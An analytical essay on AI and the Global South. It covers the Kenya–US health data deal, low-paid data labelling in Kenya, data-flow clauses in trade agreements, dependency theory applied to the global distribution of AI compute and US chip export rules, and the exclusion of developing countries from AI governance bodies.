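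In *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, the lawyers Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) argue that the agreement leaves Kenya with ownership of the data but without control over it. They report that Kenya keeps "sole ownership", that Kenyan law prevails in a dispute, and that the United States may use the data only for the agreed purposes. Kenya will also withhold data on individuals "to the maximum extent practical". But they see no clear way for Kenya to check what American officials do with the data, make them delete it on time or stop them from merging it with other data.

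Kenya's agreement promises aggregates, which are counts such as the number of people in a county who take HIV medicine. *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American envoy, Carla Benini, defended the deal by saying that patient data was anonymised. An anonymised record still describes one patient, without the name, and someone with other data may be able to identify them. If Benini was using "anonymised" precisely, the two governments are describing different kinds of data.

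Kenyan judges suspended the data sharing in December 2025, as Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* reported, and another order that month blocked the whole framework. The Court of Appeal lifted the broader order in May 2026. It held that patients who depended on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might die without it, according to the summary in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Kenya's need for the money, which had given the United States its bargaining power, also persuaded the judges to let the deal proceed. The court has not decided whether the deal violates the constitutional right to privacy.

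Other governments accepted broader terms. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examined seven agreements. All of them let American officials audit data at up to 5 per cent of clinics in six countries and 4 per cent in Mozambique. A government that refuses could lose its aid, which for Nigeria would be $1.8 billion. Most of the agreements last between five and ten years, but Rwanda's lasts 25.

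Five of the seven also require governments to send the United States samples and genetic data from new diseases that could cause epidemics. A leaked template would let the United States pass these to as many as ten outside organisations, including companies. If one of them developed a vaccine "primarily" from a country's samples, the United States would "prioritize" that country's requests after meeting its own needs. This is a very weak commitment, since vaccines often draw on samples from several places.

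Some of the premises hold better than others here. The template makes the taking systematic, and the value of disease samples could easily go elsewhere. But Kenya refused to sign a specimen agreement, and the published terms of its data agreement do not give companies its data. American officials would use much of that data to check whether their own money was working, as donors have always done. The agreement also names the data's owner, so no one is treating the data as ownerless. The unequal treaties of the nineteenth century are a better historical comparison, because in them a strong state recognised a weaker one's sovereignty and then negotiated most of it away.

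Madianou's version of data colonialism fits this case better than Couldry and Mejias's. They define it by profit, but here the main party taking data is a government, which uses medicine as leverage.

### The people who label the data

AI developers also need people to label data. Arun points out that poorly paid Kenyans labelled text to make ChatGPT less violent, sexist and racist in dominant languages, though the model was unlikely to be proficient in their own languages.

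Time magazine reported in January 2023 that these workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They worked for the outsourcing company Sama, reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material. Several said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered managers, quality checks and premises.

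Worldcoin offered $50 in tokens for a scan that took minutes. At a wage of $2 an hour, a worker would need 25 hours to earn that much.

Data labelling is good evidence that value goes elsewhere, but it fits poorly with data colonialism as Couldry and Mejias define it, because the workers sold their labour for a wage. Arun, like the decolonial writers, thinks colonial history shaped who does this work, but that is a claim about coloniality and can be true without a new conquest.

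Kenyan courts have become important here too. In 2023 the country's labour court let Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook content moderator, sue both Meta and his former employer, Sama. The Worldcoin judgment discusses that ruling. In both cases the foreign companies had worked through local firms and objected to how the litigants had brought them before a Kenyan court. If courts elsewhere accept such objections, workers and users there can sue only the contractor.

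### Data in trade and health agreements

Many recent trade agreements limit what a government may do about data leaving the country. The Trans-Pacific trade agreement that took effect in 2018 is typical. Its members must let companies move data across borders for business, and may not require them to use local servers as a condition of operating in the country. A government can make an exception for a legitimate public policy if the measure is no stricter than necessary and is not disguised protectionism.

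If Kenya, which is not a member, were to join, its rule against sending personal data to countries without adequate protection would probably survive, because privacy is a legitimate aim. A rule that kept hospital data in Kenya so that Kenyan companies could build products from it would be much harder to defend. Agreements of this kind leave room for objections about privacy but very little for objections about who profits, which are central to the data colonialism argument.

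India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign a declaration on data flows at the G20 summit in Osaka in 2019. Indian officials said that data was a new form of wealth and that developing countries needed room to regulate it. Arun lists the World Trade Organization (WTO) among the organisations that technology companies lobby. A large group of WTO members negotiated rules for electronic commerce, but in October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals on free data flows and against data localisation (rules that keep data in the country). The text that most of the group settled on in July 2024 left those proposals out.

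The South gained less from this than it appears, because the demand moved into bilateral deals. In July 2025 Indonesia, which had refused to sign in Osaka six years earlier, promised to recognise American data protection as adequate so that companies could transfer personal data to the United States. The promise was part of an agreement that lowered American tariffs. Southern governments also don't all want localisation. African states adopted a protocol on digital trade in 2024 that allows data to flow between them, and India's data protection act of 2023 permits transfers abroad except to countries the government names.

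At the UN, developing countries prefer to treat data as a development question. The Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, set up a working group on data governance to address cross-border data flows and how the benefits of data are shared.

Benefit-sharing has gone furthest for viruses. In 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples to the WHO because it had no assurance of getting the resulting vaccines. Five years later governments agreed on a framework that linked the sharing of flu viruses to access to products. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) describes how African governments now want something similar for all pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Under their proposal:

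- samples and raw genetic data would stay with the country that provided them, or with a host it chose;
- users would register and accept common terms before getting access;
- in an emergency, manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their products, half as donations and half at cost, for distribution according to need.

Several of the governments behind this proposal have signed agreements with the United States that differ from it on almost every point. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda at least obtained a right to know who receives their samples. Public Citizen suggests that the African governments could limit the damage by sending samples only through shared databases, which the agreements permit.

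Indonesia's tactic worked because the world needed a virus that was spreading mainly there. Ordinary personal data is seldom so scarce. In *AI and the Global South*, Danish (2026) of the South Centre counts "vast data resources" and young populations as developing countries' two valuable AI assets, but warns that these countries could become mere suppliers of data and cheap labour. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, the journalist Karen Hao rejects the idea that southern countries are "data rich", because it encourages them to offer up their data for a seat at the table. Danish's view is reasonable for data that a country can withhold and a buyer cannot find elsewhere, such as recordings of a language few people speak. For other data, Hao is probably right that this is a bad bargain.

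### Objections to the comparison with colonialism

The media scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord prefer the term "data extractivism" because colonialism meant massacres, slavery and famine, whereas accepting cookies doesn't kill anyone. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers used many methods, and that legal and scientific ones replaced much of the physical force over time. They see the core of colonialism as a few people's claim to the whole world's resources.

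This is accurate about later colonial rule but less so about conquest, which is the part of colonialism they compare with data. Even with violence left out, the thesis describes appropriation on a vast scale, and the term "extractivism" conveys that without equating a phone app with the Congo Free State.

Data also differs from land in that copying it does not use it up. A Kenyan whose iris is scanned still has the iris. Arun's review contains the best answer to this objection, although it is partly a criticism of Mejias and Couldry. She thinks comparing data to stolen land or oil can mislead, because data has no raw form. Whoever records it decides which categories people fall into. Arun compares this to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. The harm doesn't depend on using anything up, and deleting one person's record would not repair it.

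Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, warned in 2017 against treating every unequal international relationship as neocolonial. He thought using the word loosely was itself a kind of orientalism, because it portrays formerly colonised countries as victims "outside change and agency". Couldry and Mejias accept this danger and insist that local resistance to data colonialism takes many forms.

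The health agreements support Casilli's argument. allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal As Zimbabwe Rejects Terms* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe and Ghana gave up American money over the data terms. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) quotes a Zimbabwean official, Nick Mangwana, as saying that aid should not be a vehicle for "strategic extraction". Zambia held out for most of a year, although a leaked American memo had discussed withdrawing aid "on a massive scale" to get access to Zambia's minerals. Zimba's *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Zambian government announced a revised deal without the clauses on patient data and specimens.

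But countries can exercise agency more easily when they have something to bargain with. Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, notes that Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer and still has a minerals deal to settle with Washington. Zambia may yet make concessions on copper in return for the data it kept.

Companies harvest data from people in Manchester and Ohio as well as in the Global South. Couldry and Mejias build this into their theory, and criticise Madianou for leaving unclear whether technocolonialism covers poor people in the North. But if the same process colonises a banker in London and a street trader in Nairobi, it cannot explain why the trader comes off worse. They say that the effects are worse where the new colonialism overlaps with the legacy of the old. This is plausible, but it would mean that the older colonialism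 explains most of the difference.

They count China as one of the two centres, so they handle it better than Kwet, who says little about Chinese companies in Africa. But they admitted in 2021 that research on China's role in the South had yet to be done. Southern states are harder to fit into any of these theories. Maleche and colleagues mention reports that Kenya's own government used health data to analyse private communications during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Uganda, where the law punishes gay sex with life imprisonment, a gay man with HIV has at least as much reason to fear the Ugandan government's access to his clinic's records as the US government's.

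"Data sovereignty" is an ambiguous remedy, because a law that keeps data in the country also keeps it within reach of the local police. Couldry and Mejias write that technological sovereignty, when it amounts to nationalism, "can be as much of a threat as data colonialism", and give Russia and Iran as examples. They would rather communities controlled their data, and they helped found the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, which calls for boycotts, taxes on the big companies and the return of data to the people who generate it.

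The usual model for community control of data is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that built its own speech recognition tool from its archive of recordings. It consulted its listeners throughout and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. Te Hiku's community had a trusted institution, a valuable archive and a clear idea of what it wanted. The Kenyans who queued for Worldcoin's iris-scanning Orb had none of these, and most of what a company could learn about them was already on their phones.

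## Dependency theory and the compute divide

A country that keeps its data at home still needs computing power to use it. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on language models, reports a complaint from the Global South that training data flows north while southern countries rent compute from the North at premium prices. Latin American economists described a similar exchange in the 1940s, in which their countries sold copper, coffee and wheat and bought machinery. They wanted to know why the sellers of machinery gained so much more from the trade.

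### Prebisch, Cardoso and Wallerstein

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who led the UN's commission for Latin America, and Hans Singer, a German-born economist at the UN, each published work around 1950 on the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. Using British trade figures, Prebisch found that a fixed quantity of food and raw materials bought about a third fewer manufactured goods in the late 1930s than in the 1870s.

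The Prebisch–Singer thesis holds that prices of food and raw materials tend to fall relative to those of manufactured goods, for two main reasons. First, people spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials as they get richer, so demand for these grows slowly. Second, workers in industrial countries had more bargaining power. Unions and large firms in Manchester kept the gains from more productive factories as higher wages and profits, whereas a constant surplus of workers kept wages low on Brazilian coffee estates, so foreign buyers got the gains there as lower prices.

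Prebisch's figures exaggerated the decline in raw material prices relative to those of manufactured goods. His prices for raw materials included the cost of shipping them to Britain, which fell sharply over the period, and later economists found a slower and less consistent decline. Oil and metals also became much more expensive in the 2000s. The reasoning about labour markets has held up better, because the question of who keeps the gains from higher productivity applies to any trade.

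The Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso and his Chilean colleague Enzo Faletto disagreed with some writers on dependency, who by the 1960s thought that poor countries tied to the world market could only stagnate. Their *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969) described dependent development in countries such as Brazil and Mexico, where foreign companies were building factories and industry was growing. Cardoso and Faletto considered these countries dependent because the technology and capital that drove their growth came from outside.

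Cardoso and Faletto also studied alliances within the dependent country between foreign firms, local business and the state. These alliances helped explain why countries with similar exports could end up very different. Cardoso and Faletto used the term "enclave" for cases where foreigners owned the mines or plantations and had few dealings with the rest of the economy.

The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, in *The Modern World-System* (1974), studied the world economy as a single unit. Core countries specialise in work that few competitors can copy, and earn high profits from it. Countries in the periphery do work that many others could do, so competition keeps their earnings low. Semi-peripheral countries do both kinds of work. Countries can move up, but an activity stops being very profitable once everyone can do it, so Wallerstein thought there would never be room for all of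 them in the core. By this standard, designing AI chips is core work and labelling data is peripheral work.

### What dependency means

In a widely used 1970 definition, the Brazilian economist Theotônio dos Santos called a country dependent when the growth of another economy conditions its own. A Duke University essay on compute describes dependence more concretely, as the loss of bargaining power over price and access when a country relies on others' infrastructure. One test is whether the buyer could soon find another supplier, or do comparable harm in return, if the supplier changed the terms.

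Most trade does not make a country dependent in this sense. Norway imports all its bananas, but it can buy them from several countries or do without them. Dependence also differs from poverty. A country that uses almost no AI may be very poor, but cloud companies have little power over it, while a rich Gulf state that runs its ministries on imported chips may be quite dependent. Two sides are interdependent when both would suffer if trade between them stopped. American chip designers need factories in Taiwan, and those factories need American software and customers, so neither could cut off the other without harming itself.

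This example uses invented figures to show how the terms of trade work. A country earns $1 billion a year abroad, $600 million from minerals and $400 million from data services such as labelling. It spends $200 million on AI services and $800 million on other imports. Five years later, its minerals sell for 10 per cent more, but its data services sell for 40 per cent less because developers have learned to generate much of their training data by machine. The country exports the same quantities as before, but its income falls to $900 million.

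| Price index | At the start | If AI becomes dearer | If AI becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals (60% of exports) | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Data services (40% of exports) | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| All exports | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| AI services (20% of imports) | 100 | 120 | 50 |
| Other imports (80% of imports) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All imports | 100 | 104 | 90 |
| Terms of trade | 100 | 86.5 | 100 |

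If AI services rise in price by 20 per cent, the country's exports buy 13.5 per cent less, as Prebisch would have expected. But the price of a given quality of AI has been falling fast. If that price halves, the terms of trade stay at 100.

Lower prices are also likely to increase the use of AI. If hospitals, banks and ministries use four times as much of it at half the price, the country's AI bill doubles to $400 million, which is 44 per cent of its export income, up from 20 per cent. The country may be better off, since it presumably thinks the services are worth buying, but it would be in much more trouble if a foreign supplier withdrew them. Cheaper AI can therefore make a country more dependent even if it proves Prebisch wrong about prices.

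### Who has the compute

Most of the computing power that the United Nations panel found in the United States and China is American. The research group Epoch AI has two other estimates of the distribution. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out where AI chips have ended up since 2022, and another dataset tracks who owns them.

| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
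|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the power of the top 500 AI supercomputers, 2025 (United Nations) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Location of AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | less than a quarter, including other American owners |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose combined share was 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their chips are in other countries, so the ownership figure can't be compared directly with the other two.

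The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats them as lower bounds. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership estimate, and its median guess is that they account for about a third of all compute in China. Even if China's share doubled, little would be left for more than 190 other countries. *LLM Harms* puts Africa's share at under 1 per cent.

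Two Oxford studies show what kind of compute other countries have. In the first, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) searched the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023. They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of data centres that customers can choose, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each one offered. They also interviewed ten experts. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, had at least one of these chips. China had 27 of these 101 regions and the United States had 22.

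The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- The Compute North has chips suited to training advanced models. It consists of the United States, China and 15 others, of which India was the only one the researchers placed in the Global South.
- The Compute South has only older chips, which are better suited to running models than to training them. Its 13 members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa.
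- The rest of the world is a "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in these companies' public clouds.

Of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the best chip, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. The interviews suggest that providers concentrate their best chips in a few places because a developer in Nairobi, for example, can send a training job to Virginia without losing much. Providers put chips for running models closer to users, who notice delays when they talk to a voice assistant. This arrangement resembles Wallerstein's division of labour, although it arose partly because of distance and costs.

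The study counts cloud regions rather than chips, and omits Google's own processors and all private clusters. It also puts Taiwan in the Compute South because the only cloud region there had older chips. Yet the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so hosting advanced compute is evidently not the only way to have power over it.

The second study, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), covers nine providers with about 70 per cent of the market. It examines where the data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. The increase since 2023 is partly real and partly due to the larger sample.

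### One data centre, layer by layer

The United Nations panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and clouds may gain access to AI while losing much of their control over its terms, standards and design. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes this kind of control as structural power, the political economist Susan Strange's term for the ability to shape the framework within which others make their choices.

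Cassava Technologies, a local company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, owns and runs a data centre in South Africa that it calls an AI factory. Cassava chooses its customers and sets its prices, and the data centre is subject to South African law. But its electricity comes from a national grid that is expected to have shortfalls as coal plants retire.

Cassava's chips come from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder in the company, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). Nvidia relies on TSMC to make the chips, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United Nations panel finds that each of these three firms has at least 80 per cent of its market. Cassava owns the chips it has bought, but it will need new ones in a few years and has few suppliers to choose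 from.

Software ties the company more closely to Nvidia because engineers usually write AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to adapt them before they run well on a rival's chips.

The next layer is the model. The developer of a proprietary model can raise its price or withdraw it, but once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, nobody can take it back.

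Finally, American export rules apply to American chips even after they leave the United States. Under the rule of November 2026, suppliers need a licence if a data centre anywhere provides Chinese companies with more compute than roughly 760 H100s. In 2025, Cassava announced plans for about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, so it could not offer most of them to a Chinese customer without American approval.

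A South African hospital still gains a lot from such a centre. Its records can stay in the country, its money goes to an African company, and South Africa's regulators can inspect the centre. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that countries in the Compute South can at least decide which systems run on their territory. But the important decisions about chips still happen in California and Washington. Stanford HAI similarly concluded that the "AI sovereignty" products Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments often rearrange dependence more than they reduce it.

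The US government owns very few of the world's AI chips, but it sets the terms for others because it has jurisdiction over the companies that design them. Cassava does not set the terms, even though it owns its machines. SAIIA's conclusion that "whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else" is therefore only partly right.

### The American rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent American chips in other countries, although they could not import the best ones. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which took effect the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that companies should not be able to get round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

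The rule has two main parts, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). First, data centres that serve Chinese companies need a licence, which existing centres have 90 days to get. Second, anyone exporting advanced chips to Brazil or to four Southeast Asian countries (Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia) must get a licence, because the US government thinks these destinations carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This second requirement also covers re-exports and transfers inside each country, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026).

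Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the second part if they file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. This is a clear example of what dependency theory describes, because a core state has given its own firms an advantage inside another country's economy in the name of security.

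The security concern is nonetheless real. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, a company based there, over servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

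Governments in the region responded cautiously. They had good reason to, because the US government had threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules. Malaysia's trade ministry said that it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls, and the government began to review chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

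By early December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had called the situation "quite worrying" and said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He was negotiating with Washington and working on a common position with Singapore and other neighbours, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

China, the target of these controls, had much more leverage than Malaysia because it could threaten American factories' supply of rare earths, and it has had more success in negotiating. In late 2025 it agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need, and in exchange the United States suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In January 2026 the United States also began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip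 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### Four hard cases

Malaysia fits Cardoso and Faletto's theory well because it is developing and dependent at once, which the version of dependency theory that predicts stagnation cannot explain. Its data centre industry has grown quickly and is one of the government's priorities. The industry looks like an enclave, because the chips and many of the owners and customers are foreign, while Malaysia supplies land, water and electricity. But Malaysian workers have assembled and tested chips since the 1970s, so the country also has an older electronics industry with its own skills.

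The Gulf states show that money alone does not end dependency. In the Oxford census of 2023, the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with AI chips. It has since used cheap energy and huge state funds to become one of the most ambitious builders of data centres. Yet G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had to give up Chinese hardware to reassure the US government. G42 and the Saudi company Humain also needed US permission to buy Nvidia's leading chips, which they received in November 2025 for up to 35,000 each. Abu Dhabi collects some of the core's profits through its shares in American AI companies, but it does not have the core's control.

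India is harder to place. It sells more than $200 billion of software and business services abroad every year. This is skilled work, but AI can increasingly do much of it. The government rents out tens of thousands of AI chips to Indian researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices, though nearly all of them are foreign designs. SAIIA points out that India requires some data to stay in the country but still processes much of it on American platforms. Semi-periphery is a reasonable label, but it covers so many different situations that it is little help in predicting what India will do next.

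China fits dependency theory worst, because the theory gives each country a single position and China is dependent in one layer but a core country in others. It relies on foreign technology for its best chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain. But Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 13 from everywhere else, according to the United Nations panel. China can also retaliate, as the rare earths deal showed.

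### Objections from open models and from East Asia

One objection is that open-weight models have made the argument out of date. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. Both can keep using the versions they have downloaded whatever the US or Chinese government does, and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Small models have also improved. Stanford HAI reports that one open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

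The strongest argument against a pessimistic reading of the compute figures is that a ministry does not need the world's best model to summarise documents or answer farmers' questions. Most governments can obtain the hardware for a small model, so a country's share of global compute is a poor guide to whether it can do such work.

Open models do less to give governments control. A government can adapt the model it has, but cannot make a foreign developer release the next one, and SAIIA reports that Chinese firms have begun to hold back their best systems. The government also needs chips to run the model. A country that has downloaded models and owns its hardware could keep using them for several years after a cut-off, which is much better than renting everything. It would become dependent again when the hardware wore out or rivals elsewhere had much better technology. The United Nations panel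 adds that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the models that make governments more independent are also easier for criminals to misuse.

South Korea and Taiwan are a more serious problem for the theory. Both were poor, recently colonised and dependent on American aid in the 1950s, and today the AI industry cannot do without them. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. *US AI imports surge, report finds*, an Insurance Business article on a study of AI-related trade by the insurer Allianz Trade, reports that Taiwan's exports grew by 62 per cent and South Korea's by 105 per cent year on year in early 2026.

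Wallerstein would reply that a core power sometimes invites a country to rise. The United States wanted strong allies next to China and North Korea, so it gave South Korea and Taiwan aid, opened its market to their goods and tolerated their protectionism. This is good history, but many other countries received American aid without producing a company like TSMC. The South Korean and Taiwanese governments also carried out land reform, trained engineers and made support for companies conditional on results. Their success refutes the claim that countries can't escape the periphery, and supports Cardoso and Faletto's view that much depends on a country's internal politics.

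It is less clear whether others can repeat this. TSMC was founded in 1987, when a leading chip factory cost a small fraction of what it does today and an American firm was glad to hand over the manufacturing.

### Four remedies

The Egyptian-French economist Samir Amin recommended delinking, which meant making foreign trade serve domestic priorities rather than giving it up. China has come closest to this in AI, helped by a market of 1.4 billion people. Russia has built its own cloud services, separate from the American ones, but mostly because of sanctions, and it has produced few frontier models. A country the size of Ghana would have to do without AI chips if it delinked from the foreign supply.

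Pooling compute looks more practical. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries outside the United States and China share just enough compute to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. Finland's LUMI supercomputer, which several European countries share, shows that this can work. Its 11,912 AMD processors are less than 0.1 per cent of the worldwide total, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, but they are enough to adapt models and test them independently. The African and Southeast Asian projects now in preparation would still depend on American or Chinese chips, and the host country would have power over its partners.

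To bargain over chips, as over health data, a country must have something the other side needs. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares current demands for AI sovereignty with the struggle for sovereign oil, in which exporting states took over their wells and then raised prices together. But oil exporters sold something everyone needed, while most southern countries buy AI. A few have minerals to bargain with. Indonesia banned raw nickel exports in 2020 to get companies to process the ore there. They did, though Chinese firms own most of the smelters. SAIIA would like the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, to negotiate for chips together. That would help the smaller members only if China, which competes with them for the same chips, joined in good faith.

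Countries could also specialise in one step of the supply chain and become hard to replace, as Taiwan did. *Programmable Sovereignty* favours coordinating these choices so that countries don't all pick the same step. Malaysia could build on chip packaging, and African developers on models for African languages, such as InkubaLM, which African teams built and own. Specialising in raw minerals or basic labelling would put countries back in the position Prebisch described. Even a monopoly like that of the Dutch company ASML gives limited protection, since members of the US Senate have proposed bills to make the Netherlands match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

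## Exclusion from rule-making

Malaysia had no say in the American chip rule of November 2026. Kenya has a seat in the network of AI safety institutes but lacks the technical capacity to test imported models for itself. Critics would call both countries excluded, though an invitation would do nothing for Kenya and a training budget would do nothing for Malaysia. Exclusion from AI governance takes at least four forms:

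- A government may have no seat. The G7 countries and the European Union drew up the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and no developing country belongs to the G7.
- A government may have a seat but no staff or money to use it. Southern members of the main international committee on AI standards often abstain from its votes.
- A government may speak without altering the text. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, but as non-members of the Council they had no vote.
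- A government may have no part in a rule that applies to its people anyway. The EU's AI Act covers a company in São Paulo if it sells an AI system in the EU, or if people there use what the system produces.

It is hard to prove that a government's input had no effect. Okolo and Raji note that none of the five Latin American countries had signed the convention by July 2025. This may mean that they disliked the result, but governments also delay signing treaties for reasons unrelated to the text. To assess their influence, a researcher would have to compare the five countries' proposals with the final version.

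### How the UN arrived at 118 countries

The best-known figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Of the UN's 193 member states, seven were party to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives that the Body selected, and 118 were party to none.

The seven initiatives were the OECD principles and the G20 principles, both from 2019, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. A country counted as a party only if its own government had endorsed the text, so belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

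| UN regional group | Countries party to none | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The seven countries that were party to every text are the members of the G7. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because one of the texts was a G7 statement, which no other country could have joined. Without that statement, nine countries would have been party to every text. The number party to none would still have been 118, because every G7 member had also endorsed other texts.

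The figure of 118 also depends on which initiatives the Body included. It left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which reached nearly every government. It therefore measured membership of initiatives outside the UN, in a report that recommended new UN institutions. But it counted countries that had helped draft the Council of Europe's convention as parties to it, including Peru and Uruguay, which had not signed. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, still cites the count as evidence that the most important texts have hardly been global, and discloses that he was the Body's principal researcher.

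Formal participation has grown considerably since 2024. Only 75 countries were party to any of the seven initiatives, so when 86 signed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, at least 11 of them must have come from the 118 that were party to none. By the same arithmetic, at least 88 of the 118 sent a delegation to the Global Dialogue in Geneva. African researchers also sit on the UN's Scientific Panel, as the research network AI4D reported. Fewer governments are now excluded entirely, but attending a two-day meeting gives a government much less influence than helping to write a text.

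Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, found a "stark representation gap" at the New Delhi summit, even though African governments had joined the working groups that prepared it.

### Who writes the technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, writes documents on topics such as terminology, risk management and bias. Companies follow these documents voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. But the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages governments to base their technical rules on international standards, except where a standard would not serve a legitimate aim. A country that does not take part in the committee may therefore later find the committee's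 work in its own draft regulations.

Participating members of SC 42 vote on drafts, while observing members follow the work and can comment. Both groups have grown.

| Date | Participating | Observing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | ISO |
| September 2024 | 39 | 26 | *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) |
| June 2025 | 45 | 25 | Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* |

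India, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe are among the participating members of SC 42, and each country has one vote. By these measures, the committee is far more open than the G7.

The committee's leadership is less varied. In November 2024 its chair and manager were both American, and the heads of its five working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). One South African helped lead a joint group on language. The chair has held the post since the committee began, and ISO lists the current term as running to the end of 2027.

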